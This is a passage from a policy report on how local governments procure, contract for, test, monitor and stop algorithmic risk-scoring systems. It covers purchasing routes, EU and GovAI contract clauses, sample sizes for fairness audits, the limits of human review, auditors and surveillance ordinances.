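Other pressure comes from outside the agency. Kawakami and colleagues interviewed staff at American public agencies about how they decide whether to build or adopt AI tools. According to Chappidi and Singh, they found that pressure from external organisations was a critical influence, and that there was a disconnect between the concerns of frontline workers and those of people with more power in the agency. Examples of outside pressure include the British welfare ministry's encouragement of risk-based verification and the federal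 grants for police tools. If a department adopts a system mainly because of outside money or advice, it may have little reason to keep it once the money runs out or the advice changes.

Governments also copy one another, as Oregon did when it modelled its child-protection tool on Allegheny's. Copying is sensible if the first government has measured its results and the second has similar records and staff. But a government can also copy a tool without deciding whether it should use a score at all. Most of the people Chappidi and Singh surveyed reported no formal process for making that decision.

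### Endings that nobody counts

All these collections include only endings that somebody noticed. Suppose a country's cities drop 30 systems, 5 after a public scandal and 25 by letting a contract lapse. A researcher working from news reports might find 4 of the 5 scandals and 2 of the 25 lapsed contracts. Scandal would appear to explain two thirds of the endings, when the true share is one sixth. The two unnamed British councils are real examples of the problem, because the researchers learned of them only through anonymous interviews for another project.

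Even when a tool is known to have been abandoned, the reason may be unclear. In September 2020, police in Durham, England, stopped using a tool that predicted reoffending. In response to a freedom of information request, they said that "the model was no longer being supported" but did not say who had made the decision. Two years earlier, the force had stopped feeding the tool a commercial data set that sorts households into social types. It gave cost as the reason, although a civil liberties group had exposed the practice that year. Cost and public exposure are both plausible motives, and the public record is not enough to separate them. Redden and colleagues acknowledge this difficulty, especially in judging whether press coverage caused a decision or only came before it.

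The collections also don't show what share of systems governments drop. Redden and colleagues set out to find cancelled systems, so they have no surviving ones for comparison. Johnson and colleagues counted 24 of their 40 cases as abandoned, but this is not a failure rate, because they chose cases partly for the amount of public documentation. They also counted PredPol as abandoned because at least one customer had dropped it, though others still used it. About 4 percent of the 2,109 entries in the incident database involved abandonment, but the entries are reported incidents and controversies, not a sample of all systems in use.

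Calculating a true rate would require a list of every system that governments have started, including those that attracted no attention. Many governments, like Rotterdam in 2021, could not supply their part of that list.

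## How cities buy these systems

A city may lack a complete list of its algorithms partly because it can acquire them without making a central record. In *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI*, Johnson, Silva and colleagues (2024) quote a city employee who believed their city had never bought anything related to AI, though colleagues in the same city said it had.

Nari Johnson and her colleagues interviewed 19 employees of seven American cities between December 2023 and June 2024. Most worked in technology or innovation departments, and a few handled purchasing or budgets. All seven cities used AI from outside vendors, and five could not build their own. The researchers found participants through personal contacts, mostly in larger cities, and did not interview vendors, so the study is better evidence of how purchases can go wrong than of how often they do.

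### An ordinary purchase

In Washington, DC, a department that wants to buy a tool must estimate the cost and write a scope of work, which sets out what the tool should do and how the city will measure its performance. The DC Office of Contracting and Procurement's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Procurement Handbook* (2025) advises agencies to compare an AI tool with a human doing the same task, such as translating or summarising documents. A risk score is harder to test this way, because the right answer may emerge only after an investigation.

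Next, the city publishes a request for proposals, vendors submit detailed offers, and a panel of staff scores them. Washington's handbook allots up to 75 points for technical merit and 25 for price. In one of the cities Johnson and colleagues studied, ten employees gave each vendor between 1 and 15 points on criteria such as the project plan and the team's qualifications. They then met to choose three vendors for a live demonstration. A well-organised vendor can score well on such criteria even if nobody has tried its model on the city's own records.

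The city and the winning vendor then sign a contract, usually based on a template from one side's lawyers. Some city councils must approve every contract, which gives residents a chance to object, but others never vote on them. Staff often can't use the system until the city has signed, because the vendor keeps it behind a paywall. Several employees did not regret the terms they had agreed to until a system had caused harm. When one city struggled to reach its vendor, it found that the contract allowed it five support calls.

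The natural time to ask whether a system worked is when its contract comes up for renewal, but that can be years away. *How State Governments Should Purchase AI* (Kim and Kesari, 2026) reports that the contracts in a collection of more than 600 state AI contracts lasted seven years on average. Chicago's police went through six versions of their model in the same length of time.

### Routes around the process

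Johnson and colleagues conclude that cities get most of their AI without a formal competition. They base this on interviews rather than a count of purchases, but staff described many ways it can happen.

| Route | How the system arrives | What the city may skip |
|---|---|---|
| Free trial or gift | A company, foundation or university supplies it at no charge | Competition, and often negotiation |
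| Purchase below the bidding limit | A department pays with a city purchasing card | Competition and central review |
| Staff subscription | An employee signs up for an online service | Telling anyone else |
| Grant | Outside money pays for it, as in Chicago | Weighing it against other uses of the city's budget |
| Add-on | A vendor adds an AI feature to software the city already uses | A new decision to buy |
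| Joined contract | The city adopts terms that another government negotiated | Its own competition and negotiation |

City staff can make purchases below a set price, called the bidding limit, without inviting competing offers. A procurement director said that cities use this limit to sort purchases by risk, assuming that expensive projects are riskier. That makes sense for office furniture, but a cheap or free system can affect thousands of people. For example, the data company Palantir gave New Orleans its predictive policing software as a "philanthropic gift".

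Free and inexpensive tools can also put data at risk. An employee in one city used a free transcription tool that could have passed residents' information to the vendor, which might have used it to improve its models. The city's technology department often learned of inexpensive purchases only after other departments had made them. Another city required a central review regardless of price, even for donations.

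AI features added to existing software are harder to catch because the city has already signed the contract. One city stopped paying for the video-call service Zoom because it was uncomfortable with the AI notetaker. Six of the 19 employees said they struggled to switch off AI features in software their cities could not easily do without. Software agents that carry out tasks themselves can arrive the same way.

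Joining another government's contract, known as piggybacking, saves a city the work of running its own competition. The City of Santa Ana's *Knowledge Assistant Licensing Agreement* (2026) with the vendor Madison AI has an appendix that lets other public bodies join. But a joining city often does not renegotiate the contract, so it also lacks any terms the first city forgot to ask for.

### Reviews without the power to refuse

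When a purchase did reach a city's technology staff, they usually checked whether the software was secure, easy to use and compatible with existing systems. Johnson and colleagues point out that such reviews assume the software does what its programmers intended. Risk-scoring software can run without faults and still predict badly. One city bought a chatbot without discussing the risk of wrong answers with the vendor.

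Three of the seven cities had added a separate AI review, but vendors often refused to answer its questions, citing intellectual property. They declined to say whether they would train their models on the city's data, or how accurate the system was for different demographic groups. Protecting intellectual property is an understandable reason to keep code and training data secret, but a weaker reason to withhold error rates, which reveal much less about how a model works.

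Some staff did not know how to judge vendors' answers. A privacy specialist described asking vendors for their R-squared value, a measure of how closely a model's predictions fit the data, and then wondering, "How do we know if [what is reported] is good?"

How much a review affected a purchase depended largely on the reviewers' authority. In one city, policy made the review a condition of purchase, and the technology director refused to buy a system whose vendor said basic performance information was "proprietary". Elsewhere, reviewers could only advise, and many purchases went ahead even though the vendor had not met the city's standards. In another city, departments such as the police did not have to consult the technology staff. Giving reviewers a veto would cost little, but it would not affect systems that departments buy without consulting them.

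### Terms that let a city evaluate and leave

A contract largely determines what a city can find out about a system and how much it costs to stop using it. Kim and Kesari classified 3,771 provisions in 215 AI contracts from California, Florida and Utah. Standard legal text made up 77 percent of the provisions, and transparency terms such as audit rights made up 5.3 percent. Fairness and accountability terms made up about 2.4 percent, or about 90 provisions, so more than half of the contracts must have had none.

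In Michigan, a state system for detecting unemployment fraud wrongly accused more than 34,000 people between 2013 and 2015. According to Kim and Kesari, neither the contract for that system nor the ten-year contract for its replacement had meaningful terms on bias testing or independent audits. Such terms would have given the state a right to look for the errors, though the state would still have had to act on it.

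A city first needs access to the system's outputs and its logs, the automatic records of what the system did. If the hypothetical county bought its model and received only the names of the 1,000 people flagged, it could investigate them and count the 800 false positives, but without the scores it couldn't tell whether a higher threshold would have avoided most of them. The European Commission's *Model contractual clauses for the public procurement of High-Risk AI* (2025), a set of terms that public bodies can attach to a contract, require the supplier to keep the logs it controls and hand them over when the contract ends. Real-time access is optional, so a buyer that leaves it out may have to wait years for a full record.

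The city also needs the right to test the system and publish the results. Otherwise the vendor's accuracy figure may be the only one, and the next city has to discover the same faults again. The European Commission's clauses allow an audit once a year or after a substantial modification, and let the buyer publish the conclusions. The buyer pays the auditor and a reasonable fee for the supplier's costs, but owes the supplier nothing if the audit finds that the supplier failed to meet its obligations. However, the audit checks compliance with the contract, so a supplier can't fail it for poor accuracy unless the contract says how accurate the system must be.

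Test results go out of date when the model changes, as happened in Chicago. A city can repeat its test before relying on the new version if the vendor gives advance notice. The EU clauses require updated documentation after a substantial modification, but do not clearly require notice beforehand. Their definition also excludes changes the supplier planned for in its first assessment. A buyer that wants time to test should add its own notice period.

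A city that has no right to get its data back when it leaves a vendor may lose the records it needs to judge a replacement. The EU clauses require the supplier to return the buyer's data in a common file format that the buyer chooses. A city buying a risk score should make sure that this data includes past scores and what investigators found. Kim and Kesari warn that staff can come to know the vendor's system instead of the underlying process, so data alone may not be enough. Washington's handbook therefore tells agencies to require a plan for switching vendors.

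A city uses an acceptance test to check whether it has received what it ordered. A software agreement from the City and County of San Francisco (2026) defines acceptance as the city's notice that the software meets the specifications in its documentation. The contractor must obtain that notice within a set period. Without such a test, a city can owe the full price for a system that it has merely installed. The specifications matter too, because a risk score could meet every technical requirement and still find no more errors than staff already do. The hypothetical county's investigators find 150 errors in every 1,000 files, so its contract might require the model to find at least 180.

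Under the EU clauses, by contrast, delivery occurs when the supplier tells the buyer that the system meets the agreed conditions. The clauses have no acceptance procedure or payment terms. The Public Buyers Community (2023), an EU-hosted network for public-sector buyers, explained in an earlier draft that the main contract should already cover both.

A vendor whose pay does not depend on results earns the same whether or not its system helps. Kim and Kesari propose shorter contracts and the rule "no test, no renewal". Tying payment to a result can backfire if the city chooses the wrong one. A vendor paid for every flag would have a reason to lower the threshold for flagging. Flint's legal settlement, which counted excavations, may have encouraged the city to dig where there was little lead. Errors found per 1,000 investigations would be a better measure for the county, as long as someone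 other than the vendor counts them.

### The GovAI templates

Few cities could draft all these terms themselves. Vendors hesitated even to give San José information about privacy and data use. The City of San José's *Government AI Coalition* describes how city staff shared their experiences with other agencies and held a first meeting with about 50 of them in November 2023. The resulting GovAI Coalition published its first templates in March 2024, including a fact sheet for vendors to fill in and standard contract clauses. By August 2025 it had more than 850 member agencies (GovAI Coalition, 2025).

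*Disclosure or Marketing?* (Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than 300 public bodies and hundreds of vendors have used the fact sheet. The sheet has 23 open-ended questions on matters such as training data, performance and intended use. The researchers scored 39 completed sheets from 1 to 3 on how much they disclosed, and interviewed nine people from vendors and ten from public agencies.

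The sheets scored best on explaining a product's purpose, where 16 of the 39 got the top score. But 21 gave no performance results, including 18 that named a measure without giving a number. One vendor reported "90% response accuracy based on internal testing", which is as uninformative as the 91 percent accuracy a vendor could advertise to the hypothetical county. None of the reported tests used public data, so a buyer could not compare products.

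Vendors had several reasons to say little. The coalition publishes completed sheets, and vendors feared that competitors could also use public records laws to obtain what they told a government. Some had built their products on another company's model and did not know what data it was trained on. Many also treated the sheet as advertising. Kuehnert and colleagues, who worked with the coalition on the study, advise cities to use the sheet to start a conversation and not to rely on it as a technical evaluation. A blank answer can still be useful if it prompts a reviewer to ask again before the city signs a contract.

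The standard clauses are stronger because they legally bind any vendor that signs them. Most of the cities that Johnson and colleagues studied planned to adopt only the parts that mattered most to them. Everett, Washington, a city of about 110,000 people, agreed to similar terms in July 2026, in a two-year contract worth $460,000. The City of Everett's *Govstream Service Agreement* (2026) requires the vendor, Govstream, to give the city the means to measure false positives and other errors, let staff override any output, and cooperate with audits at no extra charge. Under the City of Everett's *AI Supplemental Terms*, the city can order Govstream to stop using an AI feature immediately. Once the city gives notice of a problem, Govstream has 30 days to show that it has fixed the feature or confirm that it is unsuitable.

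Everett's contract with Govstream gives the city unusually clear powers to evaluate and stop the system, but the performance clause lists measures of error without setting a level the vendor must reach. Everett would have to decide how many false positives are too many, and then persuade Govstream that the contract supports its view.

### The EU's model clauses

The Public Buyers Community's *Draft EU Clauses* (2023) adapted standard terms that Amsterdam had written in 2018 for buying algorithms. The city later built its Smart Check model itself, so terms for outside suppliers would have done little to prevent that model's problems.

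Albert Sanchez-Graells, a scholar of procurement law, calls the EU model clauses mostly "an empty regulatory shell". His main example, in *No meaningful progress on EU model clauses for AI procurement*, is accuracy. The clause refers to an annex that contains only an instruction to describe the required levels. An inexperienced buyer is likely to let the supplier set them, while a buyer with the expertise to do so hardly needs the template. The criticism is convincing on accuracy but less so on audits, logs and the return of data, where the high-risk version gives an inexperienced buyer firm rights it might not have thought to request. A "light" version, for systems that EU law does not class as high-risk, originally had no default terms on audits.

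The clauses are voluntary, and there is little evidence of how many governments use them. Buyers download them from the European Commission's page *Updated EU AI model contractual clauses*, which gives no figure for uptake.

### Cost, competition and small towns

The Open Contracting Partnership's *Contract clauses*, a guide for public buyers, warns that unrealistic demands about transparency or accuracy can prolong negotiations or make them fail. Reviews and audits also take staff time and money. San José limits both by sorting requests by risk. According to Kim and Kesari, its privacy office approves low-risk systems quickly and reserves the fact sheet, an impact assessment and testing for high-risk ones. The office has no dedicated budget line, but its work still takes staff time.

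Strict terms could also reduce the number of bidders. Kuehnert and colleagues found that small firms without legal staff worried most about disclosure, so these firms may drop out first. Kim and Kesari instead expect more bidders, because new firms would know from clear standards what to prepare. Neither group counted bids, so the effect on competition remains uncertain. A city can reduce the risk of losing bidders by asking for less paperwork and more testing. For example, a vendor can score 1,000 of the city's old files without revealing its method, and the city can compare the scores with what its investigators found.

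Small towns have little bargaining power with vendors. Plainfield paid $20,500 for its first year of PredPol. If an independent audit cost $50,000, it would more than triple a bill of that size, and the vendor might rather lose the sale than cooperate. If 20 towns bought the system together, each would pay $2,500 towards the audit, and the vendor would have far more to lose by refusing.

Joint purchasing is already common, but it has not reliably produced good contracts. In the collection of state AI contracts, more than four in five came through a single purchasing programme, NASPO ValuePoint, in which one state negotiates terms that others can adopt. Kim and Kesari warn that any gap in the first contract spreads to every government that joins. The GovAI Coalition's hub for sharing contracts held more than 50 by August 2025. Joint purchasing can help small towns if the first buyer negotiates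 strong terms and later buyers check them before joining.

Each town would still need its own acceptance test, because its records and base rate may differ from those of the others.

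## What staff must be able to test and monitor

An acceptance test is only part of the work. Eight tasks fall to the deployer, whoever built the system.

| Task | People | Data |
|---|---|---|
| State a measurable aim | The service's manager and someone who knows the casework | An outcome that staff can count |
| Measure the existing process | An analyst, and investigators to check a random sample | Past decisions and their results |
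| Test on local data | An analyst who does not work for the vendor | Old cases with known results that the vendor has not seen |
| Run a silent trial | An analyst and extra investigators' time | Live cases, with the scores hidden from staff |
| Train users | A trainer who knows both the model and the casework | Real examples of right and wrong scores |
| Record overrides | Every user, and a supervisor who reads the reasons | The score, decision, reason and later result for each case |
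| Watch for change | An analyst with time set aside for it | Flags, errors and overrides by month and group |
| Plan the exit | A manager with the power to stop, and staff who can work without scores | Written conditions for stopping, and a list of where scores are stored |

An aim is measurable if staff can later use a count to check whether they met it. "Reduce fraud" is too vague, but the hypothetical county's contract target of 180 errors per 1,000 files is measurable. The choice of what to count can change the conclusion. Liu and colleagues describe a healthcare algorithm that seemed equally accurate for Black and white patients when researchers judged it by the cost of their care. When researchers judged it by patients' health needs, they found significant racial disparities, because Black patients typically incurred lower costs than white patients with similar needs. A local government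 can reduce the risk of being misled by one measure if it checks whether its conclusion holds for a second outcome.

To measure how well its existing process works, the county would check a random sample of files as well as those its investigators choose. It should also test a simple rule, such as checking the oldest claims first. Liu and colleagues cite research which found that, in Wisconsin, facts about schools and districts could be used to direct help to likely dropouts as effectively as individual risk scores. If a simple rule does as well as the model, the county can skip the remaining tasks.

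A vendor's results from elsewhere can't replace a test on local data. Liu and colleagues give the example of a widely used hospital model for detecting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In a test by outside researchers, the model missed 67 percent of patients with sepsis, even though it raised alerts for 18 percent of all hospitalized patients.

In a silent trial, the model scores live cases while staff decide as usual without seeing the scores, so the scores affect nobody at first. But staff learn the facts of a case only by investigating it. Investigators must therefore also check some cases that the model selected and staff did not, without being told which ones those are.

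The National Association of Counties' guide *Key Artificial Intelligence (AI) Issues Facing U.S. Counties* (2026) recommends that a county run a 60-to-90-day pilot on its real data before signing a multiyear contract. In that time the county can find out whether the software can read its records, but probably not whether the model outperforms its staff, because a county that investigates 1,000 files a year would finish only about 165 to 245 during the pilot.

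After launch, an analyst has to distinguish real changes from chance variation. Suppose 20 percent of the county's flags are correct in the long run and investigators check 83 a month. Chance alone will move the monthly share of correct flags between about 11 and 29 percent, so one bad month is little evidence of a real change. The quarterly share should stay between about 15 and 25 percent. The analyst can also track the share of people flagged, without waiting for any investigation to finish. Someone has to be responsible for the monitoring, since Rotterdam's code included a bias check that nobody ran.

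Before launch, when staff have less to defend, the county should write down the conditions under which it would stop using the tool. For example, it might stop if the model misses its target for a full year. NACo recommends a first contract of one or two years, which gives counties a fixed date for deciding whether to stop. The county also needs a list of where scores are stored, because Chicago's scores remained in arrest reports after its programme ended.

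### How many cases a fairness test needs

A fairness test can require far more cases than a local government has. Suppose a system wrongly flags 9 percent of applicants in one group and 11 percent in another, and a city has 800 applications from each. (The numbers are invented and the arithmetic is this reference's own.)

1. The system wrongly flags 72 people in the first group and 88 in the second, a difference of 16 people.
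2. Across both groups the rate is 10 percent. If the true rates were equal, the gap between two groups of 800 would typically vary by √(0.10 × 0.90 × (1/800 + 1/800)) = 0.015, or 1.5 percentage points. This is the standard error.
3. Dividing the observed gap by the standard error gives *z* = 0.02 ÷ 0.015, or about 1.3. By the usual convention, *z* must reach 1.96 before an analyst rules out chance.

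A gap at least this large would appear about 18 percent of the time even if the system treated both groups alike. But the city has not shown that the system is fair, because its results are compatible with anything from a gap of about 1 point in the other direction to a gap of nearly 5 points against the second group. If the true gap is 2 points, a test of this size will miss it almost three times in four. Amsterdam's pilot, with nearly 1,600 applications in all, was about this size.

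Singh, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *A Brief Tutorial on Sample Size Calculations for Fairness Audits*, give a formula for the number of cases an audit needs. With groups of equal size, the number in each is

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₁ − *p*₂)².

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two rates. The value 1.96 limits false alarms to 5 percent, and 0.84 gives the test 80 percent power, an 80 percent chance of detecting the gap if it exists. With rates of 9 and 11 percent, *n* is about 3,500.

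That figure applies if the city counts wrong flags as a share of all applications, as Amsterdam did. The city then has to investigate only the people it flagged. If it uses the false positive rate instead, only applicants without errors count towards the 3,500. If half of all applicants have errors, it would need about 7,000 applications from each group. It would also have to investigate people the system had not flagged.

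By the same formula, the county's silent trial would need about 900 investigations from each list to detect the difference between finding errors in 15 percent of the files investigators choose and in 20 percent of the files the model chooses. That is nearly two years' work for the county's investigators, though files that appear on both lists would shorten the trial.

Verdicts based on too few cases are also unstable. *Same Model, Different People* (2026) describes fairness audits that researchers repeated with the same models but different numerical settings, such as the precision of the computer's arithmetic. In one set of comparisons, the different settings changed 6 of the 17 pass-or-fail verdicts that were too close to call because of sampling error, but none of the 43 clear ones.

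### A town with 500 applications a year

A town that receives 500 applications a year, half from each group, would need 14 years to collect enough for this test. If the group with the higher rate made up a fifth of applicants, the town would need about 23 years. In a single year, it could reliably detect only a very large gap, such as 9 percent versus 17.5 percent.

A better statistical test can help when the gap is large. *FairTree* (2026) reports that, in simulations with 500 records, one test had a high chance of detecting a group difference even when the smaller group had only 100 records, while another had little chance. But a better test is unlikely to make up for several thousand missing records when the gap is two points.

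The town has three realistic options:

- **Pool data.** Fifteen towns of this size could collect enough in one year, and five could do it in three. They would all have to use the same version of the model and the same threshold, and record results in the same way. The average could still hide a town where the gap is much wider.
- **Run a longer trial and ask an easier question.** Singh and colleagues note that an organisation checking its own system may prefer to test whether it can conclude that the system is fair. If there is no real gap and both rates are 10 percent, the town needs about 565 applications from each group to rule out a gap of 5 points. That would take a little over two years, but it would leave open a gap of 3 or 4 points.
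- **Decline the use.** This makes most sense when a wrong flag could cost someone a benefit or bring an investigator to their home. A town could still use a model to decide which water meters to inspect.

### Why a person in the loop is not enough

Governments often answer doubts about a score by saying that a person makes the final decision. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) examines 41 policy documents that rely on this safeguard. Some restrict fully automated decisions, some emphasise staff discretion, and others demand "meaningful" human input. The paper concludes that most research gives little reason to expect people to reliably catch an algorithm's errors.

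Many people check less carefully once a machine has given an answer, a tendency known as automation bias. They miss problems the machine doesn't flag, and they follow its advice even when other evidence contradicts it. London police using live facial recognition judged the computer's matches correct three times as often as they actually were, although nobody required the officers to accept them.

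Staff can also ignore good advice. In a large trial that Liu and colleagues describe, some caseworkers received a tool's suggestions about which employment programme would help each jobseeker most, but largely ignored them. Judges in several parts of the United States have often overruled recommendations to release defendants, which raised detention rates. Judges have also often treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score.

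The county can therefore learn little from the number of overrides about whether staff are correcting errors. It could find out by checking a random sample of 100 flagged files that staff chose not to investigate. If about 20 contain errors, the same share as among all flagged files, the overrides are no better than chance. If only 5 do, staff are adding useful judgement.

Allegheny County's call screeners resisted some wrong scores, but they could read a family's records, and the more experienced ones had done the job before the tool existed. A clerk who sees only a name and a number has nothing to compare the score with. Reviewers also need time. Reviewing 1,000 flags at half an hour each would take 500 hours, more than a quarter of a full-time job. At two minutes each, it would take about 33 hours, but reviewers could do little more than sign off on each flag.

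*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* goes further and argues that authority to disagree with the model, an understanding of it and independence from it are each either unlikely to improve decisions or very hard to achieve. The Allegheny evidence, though from a mild test, gives some reason to be less pessimistic. A department can test its own staff during training by giving them old files with known results and changing some of the scores. If most trainees follow the altered scores, the department should not count their review as a safeguard.

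### What local governments can do now

Recent surveys suggest that few local governments could carry out all eight tasks, though none asked about the full list. *State and Local Government Workforce Survey Report 2026* (Young, 2026) provides the closest evidence. It surveyed 606 American human resources managers, most of them in local government, about AI in their own departments. Sixteen percent said they required tests for bias, 17 percent required a staff member to review every AI recommendation on hiring, disciplinary action or denial of claims, and 29 percent required training for all human resources staff. Sixty-four percent required none of these.

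Some of that 64 percent had no need for such rules, because 30 percent of respondents reported not using AI in human resources. Even if all the non-users are in the 64 percent, about half of the departments that use AI have none of the three safeguards.

English councils report similar gaps. In the Local Government Association's *State of the sector* survey (2025), 56 percent of responding councils named a lack of staff capabilities as a barrier to using AI, and 52 percent named a lack of staff capacity. Among those buying AI from suppliers, 58 percent said that not knowing how to evaluate products was a moderate or great barrier. Forty-one percent of respondents had a specific AI policy, 13 points more than a year earlier. Only a third of councils responded, so the figures for all councils could be quite different.

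Training is more common than testing, but it may not cover the skills that testing and monitoring require. *Artificial Intelligence in the Workforce* (Young, 2025) reports that 38 percent of 2,000 American state and local government employees had received AI training from their employer. Only 21 percent said their employer had discussed possible bias in algorithms with them, and 28 percent said that staff rarely or never reviewed AI-generated content.

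Smaller governments seem to have less of everything needed to test and monitor these tools. *AI Adoption in Ohio's Local Health Districts* (Schott and Warner, 2026) reports results from 54 of the state's 111 districts. Eighty-three percent used AI, but only 28 percent had a written policy, and a third had no clear person in charge of decisions about AI. Sixty-five percent had received no formal training. Among districts serving 50,000 people or fewer, only a quarter had received any.

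*AI Reached Local Governments Before Policy Did* (Silva, Schwanke and Ruff, 2026) reports a survey of 35 people, mostly senior staff in Pennsylvania municipalities of 5,000 to 20,000 residents. Most had no policy on generative AI, which produces text or images. Half named a lack of staff expertise as the biggest barrier to responsible use, and 38 percent named budgets. They wanted basic training and examples from similar nearby governments more than another written guide, so a list of eight tasks would probably not help them much unless someone shared the work.

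Even less is known about the smallest towns. *While Washington talks AI, 16,000 small towns are on their own* (Route Fifty, 2026) reports that about three quarters of American municipalities have fewer than 5,000 residents, but only 12 of them answered the main 2024 survey on AI in local government. Those 12 belonged to a professional association and were probably better run than most. Recent publications can also repeat older national figures. *How NLC’s AI & Emerging Tech Forum Is Advancing Responsible AI* (Jordan, 2026) reports that 10 percent of cities have assigned staff to AI and 9 percent of local governments have a formal AI policy, but the second figure matches one from a 2024 survey.

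Large cities also depend on outsiders to develop complex AI. *Algorithmic Governance in the United States* (2026) examines ten municipal cases and finds no city that does so entirely by itself. A city can test a model it did not build, but it needs at least one analyst who does not work for the vendor. Hiring one may be getting easier. In Young's 2026 survey, 35 percent of managers said information technology jobs were hard to fill, down from 69 percent in 2022. Small governments could share an analyst, and NACo recommends partnerships that pool data science expertise.

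### The danger of protecting an untested process

Requiring all this of a model favors existing human decisions, because caseworkers don't have to go through a silent trial. A town that rejects a score because it has too few cases to detect a two-point gap will keep relying on a clerk whose own gap might be ten points. It also has too few cases to detect a two-point gap in the clerk's decisions. If Allegheny County had needed to finish every test before launch, the racial gap in its investigations might have narrowed years later or not at all.

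This is a good argument for examining the existing process. But measuring that process is one of the eight tasks, and it is useful even to a government that never buys a model. The county may find that its investigators overlook one kind of error, which it could correct with a checklist.

A model also doesn't have to be perfect. Singh and colleagues suggest that auditors can base the gap they tolerate on how unfair decisions were before the system was introduced. This standard is fairer, but it takes more data. If staff decisions already have a gap of 1 point and the model's have a gap of 2 points, the number of applications needed from each group rises from about 3,500 to about 14,000, even if the city knows the staff's gap exactly.

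There is also reason to hold a model to a higher standard than any one clerk, because a faulty model repeats the same mistake in every similar case across the city, while a clerk's mistakes affect only that clerk's cases. The tests should therefore depend on how many people a system affects and how badly a mistake could hurt them. Flint's pipe model needed less testing before use than a model that sends investigators to people's homes.

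A county that has done the basic checks can test a system further while using it. It can show the scores to a random half of its staff, or show them for only a random half of its cases, and compare the results, much as Larimer County did with its child-protection tool. The county then learns whether the model is good, and if it is, residents get some of the benefit during the test. A small town acting alone would have too few cases for this. If it decides not to use the scores, it can still ask a second person to recheck a few randomly chosen decisions by the clerk each month.

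## Who can inspect, question and stop a system

Rotterdam's staff knew for some time that their welfare model selected some groups too often, but the city kept using it. Internal testing may change nothing unless someone outside the department can see the results and act on them.

| Check | What it can see | When it acts | Can it compel a stop? | Record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auditor or inspector general | Internal files and staff | Usually after launch | Usually not | Thorough findings, often late |
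| Elected council | What departments submit | Before purchase, if a law requires a vote | Yes | Some refusals and bans, but patchy compliance |
| Public register | What the agency writes | Any time | No | Incomplete lists |
| Records requests and the press | What the agency releases | Usually after launch | No | Few documents, but large effects |
| Panel of affected people | What officials present | Sometimes before launch | Rarely | Early warnings that officials could overrule |
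| Court | Evidence the parties must disclose | After somebody sues | Yes | Strong rulings after years of delay |

### Auditors

Auditors usually see the most. In Chicago, Los Angeles and Rotterdam, they had access to internal records and staff. The Netherlands Court of Audit, which examines the national government, used similar access to compare several agencies in *An Audit of 9 Algorithms used by the Dutch Government* (2022). Three of the nine algorithms met all the court's basic requirements. The auditors had looked for risky systems, so this result can't be generalized to all Dutch government algorithms.

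Many of the faults were in management rather than statistics. Six of the nine organisations did not know which staff had access to the algorithm and its data. Two had outsourced their algorithms without agreeing who was responsible for what. The police did not check their crime-forecasting system for bias. The auditors also warned that stopping an algorithm has drawbacks. When the Social Insurance Bank dropped an algorithm that assessed applications for personal care budgets, its staff had more manual work and received fewer warnings of possible misuse.

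An auditor's findings can come too late to help, as they did in Chicago, and the audited body can reject the advice. Small towns may have no auditor with the skills to examine a model.

### Councils and the surveillance ordinances

An elected council can refuse money or forbid a use, but only if it knows about the system. Many American cities have tried to solve this with surveillance ordinances, local laws that typically require a council vote before a department acquires surveillance technology. By 2021, 25 jurisdictions had some version of one, according to Pandey and Saxena (2026), in *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb*. San Francisco's, passed in 2019, works like this:

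1. The department describes how it will use the technology and how that could affect residents. This becomes the basis for a draft policy on its use.
2. The city publishes both documents at least 30 days before the Board of Supervisors, its elected council, considers them.
3. The board approves the policy if it finds that the benefits outweigh the costs and that the policy protects civil liberties.
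4. The department reports on its use of the technology, at first every year and now every two years.

The best of these laws cover some of the ways to bypass purchasing rules. Under the Berkeley Municipal Code's *City Council Approval Requirement*, the city manager needs the council's approval before seeking a grant for surveillance technology, accepting it as a gift or using it in a new way. A rule like this could have required a vote on Chicago's federal grants and Palantir's gift to New Orleans.

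But most of the ordinances were not written for risk scores. *An Algorithmic Equity Toolkit for Technology Audits by Community Advocates and Activists* (2019) concludes that most American technology legislation fails to manage automated decision systems such as predictive policing. Pittsburgh's law does cover predictive policing and requires council approval, according to *Garbage In, Gospel Out*, a report by NACDL, an association of defence lawyers. New York City requires impact reports and public comment but no council vote. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* proposes the same approval procedure for government algorithms generally, which would also cover welfare models.

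### Whether departments comply

An early review, *New CCOPS on the Beat* by DeGroff and Cahn (2021), found that compliance efforts appeared to be giving the public more insight into police technology. Later evidence from San Francisco is less encouraging. *The City Should Consider Risk-Based Monitoring of Surveillance Technology* (2025), by the city Controller's Office, reports that San Francisco had 53 approved policies by August 2024, but 31 technologies already in use when the law passed still had none. Of those, 22 belonged to the police. The law let departments keep using such technologies until the board voted on a policy, so they could delay without having to stop using them.

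The district attorney and the sheriff had exempted another 48 technologies by certifying that disclosure would obstruct their work. In March 2024 voters loosened the rules for the police, who can now try a new technology for a year before proposing a policy. The Belfer Center, a research centre at Harvard, found the same weakness elsewhere. Only four jurisdictions' laws covered every department without exempting some police technologies and investigations.

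San Francisco assigned one full-time employee to administer the law, while San José's privacy and AI team had four full-time employees and one part-time employee. San Francisco also puts a device that anonymously counts park visitors through the same process as a drone capable of facial recognition. The auditors recommended matching the scrutiny to the risk, as San José does. The Board of Supervisors disagreed, replying that the city already did this in practice and that treating all the technologies as risky promoted consistency.

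A council also depends on what the department tells it. In July 2025 Berkeley's police found that outside agencies had searched the city's licence-plate data using the terms "ICE" and "CBP", the initials of two federal immigration agencies. According to a letter in the papers of the Berkeley Police Accountability Board (2025), the police did not mention this possible violation when they later asked the council to approve cameras from the same vendor.

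Approval before purchase does not reveal later changes either. In another Californian city, a statewide search feature was active on 29 of 30 plate-reading cameras for more than a year without the city's knowledge. The Berkeley Police Accountability Board (2026) reports that more than 250 agencies made about 600,000 unauthorised searches. The police chief shut down the cameras once the problem was known, and the council ended the contract three weeks later.

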